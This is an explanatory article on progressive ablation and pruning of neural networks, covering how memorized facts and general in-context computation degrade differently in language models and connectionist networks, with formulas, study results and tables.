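# What progressive ablation of neural networks reveals about memorized versus general computation

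## What ablation is, and what counts as memorized

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network to see what changes. The word comes from biology, where it means the removal of tissue. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought it to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. "Lesion" means the same thing and is an older word from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. In progressive ablation, an experimenter removes more and more of the network and tests it after each removal. Plotting performance against the amount removed gives a curve for each ability tested, and these curves often fall at very different rates.

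A language model can recite parts of its training text and also solve problems that did not appear in it. If light damage stops the recitation but only heavy damage stops the problem-solving, the network may store memorized content apart from its general procedures, or at least support the two differently. The order could also have other causes, such as one test being harder than the other. Knowing whether the two are separate would help developers who have to remove private text or a dangerous skill from a model predict whether its other abilities will survive.

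### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. A large model has billions of them. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Units that process the same input in parallel form a layer.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through the network. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each part of the network reads from it and adds its result back.

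An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is, then copies over a mixture of their information. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a "feed-forward block") processes each token separately, sending its numbers through a wide bank of units and back. A set of heads and an MLP block make up one transformer layer. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) damaged four small language models with between 16 and 28 layers each. The largest models have many more.

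### What to cut, and what to put in its place

The smallest possible ablation removes a single weight. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, and sparsity is the fraction of weights zeroed. The weights can also be chosen at random. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the entries in one weight matrix in one layer at a time.

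A larger cut takes out a whole unit or head. Because the output of an attention block is a sum over its heads, an experimenter can put a switch in front of each term:

attention output = ξ₁ · (head 1) + ξ₂ · (head 2) + … + ξₙ · (head n)

Each head's ξ is normally 1. As *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, setting it to 0 removes that head's contribution, along with any effect it had on later layers. The weights don't change, so the experimenter can restore the head by setting ξ back to 1.

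Layer removal, or depth pruning, deletes entire layers. A layer normally takes the residual stream x and passes on x + f(x), where f is everything the layer computes. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removes a layer by passing on x alone, so the computation has one fewer step. Zeroing a quarter of the weights scattered across a network may remove about as many parameters as deleting a quarter of its layers, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

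To ablate a unit, a head or a layer, researchers must choose what to put in place of its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out the options formally. If A(x) is a component's output on input x, zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. All three remove whatever the component had computed about x. Counterfactual ablation removes less information because it chooses an x′ that matches x in everything except the detail under study. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", x′ would be the same sentence with other names. Optimal ablation, which the paper proposes, searches for the constant that harms the network's performance least.

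Zero is the most common replacement value and the easiest to implement. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and a poorly chosen replacement can itself cause errors.

### How pruning chooses its weights

People who prune networks usually want a smaller network that still works, so they look for weights that matter little. The simplest rule is to delete the weights closest to zero, because each adds almost nothing to the sum it belongs to. But the network is very sensitive to changes in some small weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, from 1992, reports that deleting by size often eliminates the wrong weights.

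Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), had replaced size with an estimate of how much each deletion would raise the error. Let E be the network's error on its training data and uᵢ its weights. If each weight changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error changes by

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error along weight i, hᵢᵢ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the error curves in that direction, and hᵢⱼ measures how two weights interact. Even their network of about 2,600 weights had some 6.5 million second derivatives, so they simplified. Training has finished, they assumed, so the network sits at a minimum of the error and every slope gᵢ is zero. They also treated the damage from several deletions as the sum of the separate damages, which removes the interaction terms, and they dropped the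 higher-order terms. What remains is

δE = ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ²

Deleting a weight means moving it from uᵢ to 0, so δuᵢ = −uᵢ, and the predicted cost of deleting weight i, its saliency, is

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ uᵢ²

A weight's saliency is half the second derivative of the loss times the squared weight. A weight of 2.0 in a flat direction, with a second derivative of 0.1, has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 in a sharply curved direction, with a second derivative of 8, has a saliency of 1.0. Pruning by size would delete the smaller weight first and do five times as much damage as deleting the larger one.

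Le Cun and colleagues trained a network, computed the saliency of each weight, deleted some of the weights with the lowest saliency, retrained and repeated. On a network that read handwritten digits, deleting by saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot. The formula predicted the error well until about 30% of the weights had been deleted. Beyond that, the terms it neglected, including interactions among the weights, became significant. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance on training or test data.

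Methods for today's language models have to use less computation. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used two of the standard ones, SparseGPT and Wanda, in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. Both run a small sample of text through the network and, layer by layer, choose deletions that keep each layer's output close to the original. Neither retrains the model. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but SparseGPT adjusts them to compensate for the deletions, so a curve from SparseGPT includes some repair as well as damage.

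Mozer and Smolensky were already pruning networks in 1988 to understand them as well as to compress them, complaining that when one looks inside a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo". In *Skeletonization*, they defined the relevance of a unit as the error without it minus the error with it, and removed the least relevant units one at a time. One of their examples bears directly on memorization. A tiny network had four on-off inputs, A to D, and had to switch its output on whenever A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. Training produced one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception. Averaged over 100 runs, the relevance of the rule unit was 1.49 and that of the exception unit was 0.17, so pruning would remove the exception unit first and leave a network that handled 15 of the 16 cases.

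That ranking depended on the error measure. With the usual squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, 0.033 to 0.029, because the network learned the exception last and most of its remaining error was there. The order in which a pruned network loses abilities may therefore reflect the pruning criterion as much as the network.

### Three grades of memorized content

Memorized content is information about particular training items that cannot be derived from a pattern they share with others. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) turns this into a test for a single example: a model has memorized the label if it gets the example right after training on it, and the same training without that example would probably have got it wrong. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure the same idea in bits:

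memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

H stands for uncertainty, X for the training data, Θ for the process that generated the data and Θ̂ for the trained model. The first term is the uncertainty about the data that remains when the process is fully known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the model is known too. The difference is the information the model stores about those specific items.

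Training on random labels gives the purest case of memorization, because the labels follow no pattern and every correct answer on the training data has to come from memory. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, assigned each training image a random class, and trained ordinary image networks on the result. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%.

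Verbatim text is a less pure case of memorization. The usual test, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists as "discoverable memorization", splits a training passage in two, gives the model the beginning and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used beginnings of 64 tokens and continuations of 48. The result depends heavily on prompt length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) extracted nearly 80% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 800 tokens, but only about 12.5% with prompts of 50.

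Some passages also pass the test even though the model relies little on memory to produce them. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, distinguish between text that a model recalls because the training set repeated it many times and text that it can guess from its general knowledge of language. For example, a model can complete a stock phrase without remembering the document that contained it.

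Fact recall, the loosest grade of memorization, means answering a question from knowledge held in the weights, with no source in the prompt. It does not require verbatim memory. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it.

### General computation, and the cases in between

General computation is a procedure that gives correct answers on inputs the network never saw in training. The form that ablation studies of language models use most is in-context learning, in which the model works from information or examples in the prompt and its weights do not change.

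Jin and colleagues built a series of tests that move step by step from fact recall to in-context learning. The first are closed-book questions, which come without any supporting text. Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer, but a model might ignore the passage and answer from memory. In another set, the passage contradicts the true fact, so the model must read the passage to give the expected answer. In the last tests, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a mathematical function, and the model must work out the output for a new input. Knowledge of the world is little help with this task.

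Facts are hard to classify as either memorized or general. A model has to learn specifically that Paris is the capital of France, but Merullo and colleagues note that this fact isn't tied to any particular wording. A correct answer also may not be recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know where the author was born, or may only associate a Swedish-sounding name with Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier research had treated as recalled facts, and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts. They also counted 365 completions about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

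Arithmetic has the opposite ambiguity. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later produces the 31 digits may be reciting or calculating them, and even calculation may draw on stored pieces, such as single-digit products. If arithmetic fails early under ablation, researchers will report an early loss of either general computation or memory, depending on which category they put arithmetic in.

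### Dissociation and retention

A dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing five chosen attention heads lowered scores by 40.6% on school mathematics problems and by 60.2% on arithmetic, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Using average values instead of zeros gave much the same result. Ablating five heads picked at random lowered scores on the mathematics problems by about 6%.

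This is a single dissociation, and difficulty alone could produce one. If arithmetic needs more precision than the general tasks do, damage that reduces precision equally everywhere will ruin arithmetic first. A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. In the classic example from nineteenth-century neurology, Paul Broca's patients could understand language but no longer speak, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but made little sense and could not understand. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, though researchers dispute whether even a double dissociation proves separate mechanisms. A single progressive ablation curve on which factual recall fails before in-context learning is only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a different kind of ablation that makes in-context learning fail first.

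To compare abilities at all, an experimenter needs a common scale. Raw retention is the score after ablation divided by the score before it. The trouble is that guessing earns points on some tests, so a ruined model still seems to keep something. The chance-corrected form subtracts those points:

retention = (score − chance) / (original score − chance)

If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on a test with four options per question, its raw retention is 40/60, or 67%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected retention of 15/35, or 43%.

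The correction can overturn a result. After Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the model's raw retention on a multiple-choice knowledge test was 0.76, which looks robust. Its corrected retention was −0.05, which means it was guessing. The intact model had scored only 0.07 above chance, so it had little ability on this test to lose. Across their four models, the correction lowered agreement on the order in which abilities failed from 0.92 to 0.62, where 1 means identical orders.

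Different kinds of test are not equivalent, even after correcting for chance. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it the same questions in several formats. The model lost 21% of its above-chance accuracy when it had to produce the answer, but only 5% when it had to pick from a list. A study that tested facts with open questions and reasoning with multiple choice could therefore find facts more fragile even if both were equally damaged.

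## The view that damage removes stored items first

A network that has memorized a million unrelated facts must store information about each one, while a network that has learned to add needs only one procedure for all sums. If facts take up most of a network's weights and procedures only a few, removing more and more weights should destroy the facts long before the procedures.

### The capacity argument

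*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves by counting that unrelated facts need room. Suppose a network has W weights and the computer stores each in b bits. The weights then have at most 2^(bW) possible settings, so the network can behave in at most that many different ways. Now take K questions, each with V possible answers and no pattern connecting one answer to the next. There are V^K ways to fill in the answers. A network that can store any of them needs at least as many settings as there are sets of answers:

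2^(bW) ≥ V^K, and therefore W ≥ K · log₂V / b

Storing a million facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, would take about 10 million bits, or at least 620,000 16-bit weights. This minimum doubles if the number of facts doubles.

This bound does not apply to answers that follow a rule. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but the method taught in school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The same method works on numbers of any length without storing anything more.

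Trained networks store far less than 16 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues measured the limit by training small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize, so all the information the model gains is memorized. As the training set grew, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the weights and a few other trained constants). Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

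Other set-ups give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. The number of bits per parameter depends on the data and the training, but in all three studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

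At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes, in a 14-gigabyte file. At 2 bits per parameter, it would store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. If a fact takes nine bits, roughly enough to pick one year out of 500, then 25 billion bits could hold about 2.8 billion facts. Deleting 30% of the weights would remove the capacity for about 840 million of them.

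In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a given set of random facts perfectly. Their results fit the proportional rule when all parameters are counted, with 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets. The attention and MLP parameters alone seem to break the rule, because their number grew much more slowly than the number of facts, reaching only 4,617 for 49,920 facts. But those facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or some 150 bits for each of these parameters, which is far more than a parameter can hold. Most of the information had to be in the embedding table, the list of numbers that represents each token. Every person or place had its own token, so the table grew with the facts and ended up with 99% of all parameters. Basareh and colleagues also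 found that facts take less capacity to store when some follow from others, as "a is b's sibling" follows from "b is a's sibling". This is also consistent with the capacity argument, because only the part that can't be derived has to be stored.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, extends the argument to finished language models. The year a university opened can't be worked out from other knowledge, so a model has to store it. Reasoning and instruction-following can be compressed, and better training packs them into smaller models. An earlier estimate, the "Densing Law", was that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on 1,311 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among models of equal size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable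 from no change, whereas the Densing Law predicts 1.29 points. Ten times as many parameters added about 16 points. The choice of questions probably exaggerates the effect of size, since Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. It doesn't obviously explain why accuracy stayed flat over time.

### Pruning language models

The capacity argument establishes a limit on how much a network can store. It doesn't establish what happens when someone damages a particular network, which may have unused capacity. Jin and colleagues tested this in language models in 2023, using the graded series of tests described in the previous section.

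Jin and colleagues pruned two OPT models (13 and 30 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (13 and 33 billion), mainly with SparseGPT. They pruned the attention and MLP weights, which make up more than 97.5% of the parameters, but not the embeddings. For the questions, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, and every prompt included one worked example to show the format.

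The closed-book questions came from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and the open-book questions came from TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. The passages that contradict a true fact came from a fourth dataset, DisentQA.

To test learning from examples, Jin and colleagues generated random functions that sort lists of four whole numbers into classes. For each function, they showed the model 32 lists with their classes and asked for the class of a new list. They used 2,048 different functions of each of three kinds: linear classifiers (which separate classes with a straight boundary), two-layer neural networks and small decision trees. The model therefore could not have been trained on them.

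For each test, they then looked for the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of the four models stayed within 5% of its original value. The 5% is relative, so an average that started at 60% could fall to 57%.

| Test | What the prompt supplies | Sparsity tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Question only | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Passage with the answer | 50% |
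| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Passage with the answer | 60% |
| DisentQA | Passage contradicting the true fact | 70% |
| Linear classifier | 32 examples | 60% |
| Two-layer neural network | 32 examples | 60% |
| Decision tree | 32 examples | 70% |

The models tolerate more pruning on tests that depend less on stored facts. The two TriviaQA rows make the best comparison, because their questions come from the same source and they differ mainly in whether the model is given a passage.

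The order was the same with other methods and models, though the gaps were smaller. With Wanda, the models tolerated 30% sparsity on closed-book TriviaQA, 40% on the open-book version and 50% on the linear classifier task. Under SparseGPT, two versions of a third model, Pythia-12B, tolerated 20%, 30% and 50% on these tasks, in the same order.

Light pruning sometimes helped. OPT-30B's accuracy on the contradicting passages rose by 9.7% at one point. Jin and colleagues don't explain the gain, but pruning may have weakened the stored facts that conflict with the passage. In that case, the 70% in the table partly measures memory loss, not only how robust reading is.

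They also pruned the MLP and attention blocks in LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. For the linear classifier, the two kinds of block mattered about equally. This agrees with earlier research that placed factual knowledge mainly in the MLP blocks.

A bias in how pruning methods choose weights could also cause facts to be lost before procedures, even if facts took up no more of the network than procedures do. SparseGPT and Wanda use a small sample of text to judge which weights matter. Nearly every passage in the sample requires the model to use its context, so the methods will rate the weights for that as important. An obscure fact may never come up in the sample, so the methods can delete the weights behind it without apparent harm.

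For this reason, the study's most valuable experiment compares OPT models of different sizes instead of pruning one. Their developers trained each model separately on the same amount of text. Scores on both closed-book tests fell by more than 5% between the 30-billion-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. On the open-book tests, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, less than a quarter of the size of the largest, scored within 5% of it. Pruning produced the same pattern, but no algorithm chose which weights these smaller models would lack, so the match suggests that recalling facts takes more parameters than reading from context does.

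The small-model result is weaker evidence about damage, because a small model that can't answer a question probably never learned the fact, whereas a pruned model learned it and lost it. Jin and colleagues explain both results with the capacity argument. They conjecture that facts need parameters in proportion to their number, while in-context learning may depend on a small set of parameters that works like a general-purpose learning algorithm for any task. They did not verify either part of the conjecture.

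### Random sequences and compressed reasoning models

Questions about facts and questions about a passage differ in many ways besides memory. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, avoided most of these differences by using integer sequences for both. They produced 984 structured sequences with short arithmetic formulas. They made random sequences by drawing from the same integers, so a model could predict the next integer only by having memorized it. One GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters learned the structured sequences and another learned the random ones.

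Lotfi and colleagues damaged these models by quantization, which keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a limited number of values. As they reduced the number of values, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the structured ones. The test format, vocabulary and model type were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

The result fits the capacity argument closely, since rounding reduces the information each weight can carry. It doesn't show that one network stores the two kinds of content separately, because each network had learned only one kind. Accuracy was measured on the training sequences, so a model could have memorized parts of the structured ones too.

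In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. They also studied smaller models trained to imitate R1, a method called distillation. They concluded that pruning and distillation reduce a model's knowledge more than its reasoning.

One piece of evidence comes from comparing two of the imitators. The 32-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen, averaged 82.2% on three reasoning tests, and the 70-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, averaged 81.8%. On closed-book questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, the smaller model gave the exact answer 2.7% of the time and the larger one 13.3%. However, the two differ in more than size because they started from different companies' models.

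The pruning curves are more direct evidence. These are the scores of the 70-billion-parameter model under SparseGPT. AIME is a mathematics competition, FOLIO tests logic, and Temporal Sequences tests reasoning about when a person could have done something. The MuSiQue score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Sparsity | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
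| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |

Knowledge does start to decline first, between 30% and 40% sparsity, while competition mathematics starts to decline between 40% and 50%. But by 50% sparsity, mathematics has declined further, with the model keeping 42% of its AIME score and 58% of its MuSiQue score. At 60%, it solves no AIME problems but keeps some of its knowledge. The Qwen model shows no early loss of knowledge. Its MuSiQue score was 9.4 before pruning and 9.3 at 50% sparsity, while its AIME score fell from 66.7 to 30.0. This is weak evidence against the view because the Qwen model had so little of this knowledge before pruning.

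The sparsity at which performance collapses also varies more among the three reasoning tests than between mathematics and knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that performance collapses earlier on harder tests. Performance on logic and temporal reasoning holds until 60% or 70% sparsity, well after it has collapsed on competition mathematics.

Rounding the weights gave a clearer separation. When one method stored the 70-billion-parameter model's weights in 3 bits each, the model kept 71% of its AIME score and 55% of its MuSiQue score. This method removed no weights, so the model's recall of facts may depend on total storage rather than on the number of weights, which is how Zhang and colleagues put it.

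### Difficulty, answer format and the choice of procedures

Difficulty is also a problem for Jin and colleagues. They considered whether their classification tests were so easy that even a badly damaged model could pass, and made the linear classification test harder by using lists of eight numbers instead of four. The models then tolerated 80% sparsity, up from 60%.

A limit of 5% on raw accuracy is lenient when guessing scores 50%. A model that falls from 60% to 57% is within the limit but has lost 30% of its accuracy above chance. On harder tests, the intact model scores closer to chance and has less accuracy to lose. With lists of 16 numbers, the intact models were already near chance. At 80% sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen from 6.6 to 59.9. It is more likely that a model this damaged had little accuracy to lose on this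 test than that it had kept its ability to learn from examples. The comparison between closed-book and open-book questions doesn't have this flaw, because blind guessing scores almost zero on both.

Answer format affects the comparison between closed-book and open-book scores, because only the open-book prompt contains the words of the answer. Wen and colleagues found that when a pruned model could pick the right answer from a list but not produce it, the answer's first token typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Overall, pruning lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Closed-book scores may therefore fall well before the model loses the facts.

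A worked example in the prompt also recovered much of the lost performance in several languages. In Swahili, it reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. Jin and colleagues included such an example in their prompts, so their closed-book losses are probably less inflated than losses measured without one.

Scores can exaggerate the loss of reasoning as well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned reasoning models and gave them mathematics problems that the intact versions could solve. When they raised the sparsity of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never reached a final answer grew from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, about 41% of the unfinished attempts had already reached the right answer, usually early,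 before the model began to repeat itself. Allowing four times as much text corrected almost none of the failures.

If the models that Zhang and colleagues pruned failed in the same way, their mathematics scores collapsed partly because they failed to stop generating text, and reasoning survived better than the AIME scores suggest. That would support the view that damage removes facts first. But the lost facts may also be partly recoverable, so the estimate of factual loss would need correcting too.

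The most serious limit is that Jin and colleagues tested only two procedures, finding an answer in a passage and sorting lists of numbers from examples. Both are in-context learning, so success at them is weak evidence about calculation or long chains of deduction. The capacity argument doesn't settle the matter either, because a procedure that needs few weights may still fail early if it needs all of them, or needs them to be precise. Arithmetic is a likely example. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), deleting whole layers reduced average accuracy on simple arithmetic from 72.5% to 29%. Arithmetic also got worse when Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights to suppress memorized text.

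## The view that damage follows how widely an item is supported

The capacity argument treats facts and procedures as different kinds of content, but an older view does not. It comes from connectionism, the school of cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple units that learn. In a connectionist model, the same weights handle rules and exceptions. Whether an item survives damage depends on how often it appeared in training, how well it agrees with similar items, and how many units or weights help produce its answer, not on whether a person would call it a fact or an application of a rule.

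The two views often predict the same order of failure. Both predict that an obscure fact will fail early, because it is rare and agrees with nothing else. Their predictions differ for a fact that training repeated thousands of times and for a rule that applies to few cases. On the connectionist view, the fact should be hard to destroy and the rule should be easy to destroy.

### Why the first items learned are the last lost

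Each output unit in these networks converts its weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. If an output above 0.9 counts as "on" and one below 0.1 as "off", the sum must be above +2.2 for "on" and below −2.2 for "off". Training pushes the sums away from zero, some further than others.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows why with a network learning to pronounce English words from their spelling. He gave the partly trained network extra training on one other word at a time and recorded its error on "tint". Extra training on "dint" reduced the error because the shared ending has the same sound and requires the same changes to the weights. Training on "pint" increased it because the long "i" requires opposite changes. Training on "comb" had little effect. Training on the invented word "wint" had no effect because the network already pronounced it almost perfectly, so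 there was hardly any error left to correct.

Over a whole training set, regular items reinforce one another, the changes for irregular items partly cancel, and frequent items get more changes than rare ones. The network therefore learns frequent and regular items first, and their sums end up furthest from the threshold.

Damage moves the sums back towards zero. If each sum is made up of many small contributions and a random cut leaves a fraction α of them, the new sum is roughly α times the old one. Suppose a regular item has a sum of 10 and an irregular item has a sum of 4. The regular item's sum stays above 2.2 until the cut has removed 78% of the contributions, while the irregular item's sum falls below 2.2 after 45%.

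### An illustrative model of wide and narrow support

That calculation assumes that every item has many contributors. Suppose instead that two answers have the same total support, but one draws it equally from 100 units and the other from only 4. Each unit has the same chance of deletion, and an answer survives if more than half of its support remains. The answer with 4 units therefore needs at least 3 of them. If 20% of units are deleted, its chance of survival is 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or 82%.

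| Units deleted | Survival, support from 100 units | Survival, support from 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 100% | 82% |
| 40% | 97% | 48% |
| 50% | 46% | 31% |
| 55% | 13% | 24% |

A widely supported answer withstands a lot of deletion and then fails abruptly, whereas a narrowly supported one fails gradually. After about 52% deletion, the narrowly supported answer is more likely to survive, so testing only at 40% would rank the two answers in the opposite order from testing only at 55%.

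The model also does not include what the answers are. If the four units implemented a rule, such as carrying a digit in addition, the rule would fail early and look like a memory, while a passage memorized across hundreds of units would look like a general procedure.

Frequent training can make up for narrow support. Suppose extra training strengthens the four-unit answer until it needs only a little more than a quarter of its support, so any two of its units are enough. Its chance of survival rises to 82% at 40% deletion and 61% at 55% deletion, compared with only 13% for the widely supported answer at 55%.

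### Networks that learned a rule and its exceptions

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the connectionist view on a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible patterns of on-off inputs, the network had to copy the input. The other 32 patterns began with four 1s or four 0s, and for these it also had to flip the last three digits. These exceptions came up twice as often in training as the other patterns. Some of the results, as percentages of errors, were:

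| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

This is a double dissociation inside one small network, which had only twice as many hidden units as the task required. A few units and connections had so much influence on the output that losing one of them caused a lopsided pattern of errors. Those units performed no identifiable function on their own. Bullinaria and Chater found no separate modules for the rule and the exceptions, although a neuropsychologist who saw the same pattern in two patients might have inferred them.

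The two researchers published a larger study in 1995. As they made the networks bigger, they stopped finding cases in which damage destroyed the rule but spared the exceptions. Removing random units or connections, shrinking the weights, and adding noise all harmed the exceptions more than the rule. They concluded that a large enough network without modules can produce only single dissociations.

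Bullinaria later proposed checking whether a network is large enough by dividing each contribution to an output by the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total and were offset by others of the opposite sign, so removing one could change the answer completely. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were larger than the total. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

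Language models have far more units than Bullinaria and Chater's network, which had 16 hidden units, but the check concerns how much each part contributes, not how many parts there are. Removing five attention heads ruined much of Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, so for that task, at least, a model with 8 billion parameters may be as vulnerable to losing a few parts as the much smaller network.

### When the exceptions outlast the rule

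The past tense of English verbs became the standard test of the connectionist view. Most verbs follow a rule ("walk", "walked"), but some do not ("go", "went"). In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that a single network could learn both kinds.

Marchman (1993), in *Constraints on Plasticity in a Connectionist Model of the English Past Tense*, lesioned networks of this kind and got the opposite of Bullinaria and Chater's result. Regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to injury, while irregular verbs were "relatively impervious to damage". She lesioned the networks before and during training rather than after it, so they could go on learning with what remained. She thought general damage had made it harder for a single mechanism to resolve the competition between the two kinds of verb. The way her networks handled new verbs did not fit the alternative explanation, that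 the damage had knocked out a separate rule.

Bullinaria traces the conflict to how often the networks saw each verb. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, a reasonable choice since the most common English verbs are irregular. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on frequent and rare sets of both regular and irregular items, presenting the frequent sets 20 times as often. The network learned the frequent irregular items before the rare regular ones, and damage then destroyed the rare regular items more easily. He therefore argues that Marchman attributed an effect of frequency to regularity. Her networks also had only 45 hidden units and kept training after the damage, and he notes that both can change the pattern of loss.

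He then trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. By adjusting this ratio, he could produce almost any dissociation. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. The losses built up at different rates depending on whether he removed units or connections. By choosing the type and amount of damage, he could get a double dissociation even from a large, fully distributed network. The 1995 study had not found one because frequency and regularity did not work against each other in its networks.

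Languages tend towards such a balance. Rare irregular verbs drop out of use or become regular, so those that remain are mostly common. Facts and procedures also differ in how often they appear in a language model's training data. Almost every document gives the model practice at using its context, while a typical trivia answer appears in few. The gap that Jin and colleagues found between closed-book and open-book questions could therefore reflect frequency as well as storage space.

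### The rival account: a rule and a memory store

Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman argue that the brain has separate systems for rules and memorized forms. On their account, a speaker produces "walked" by applying a rule and "went" by looking it up in memory. Damage to the rule system should spare irregular verbs, and damage to the memory store should spare regular ones.

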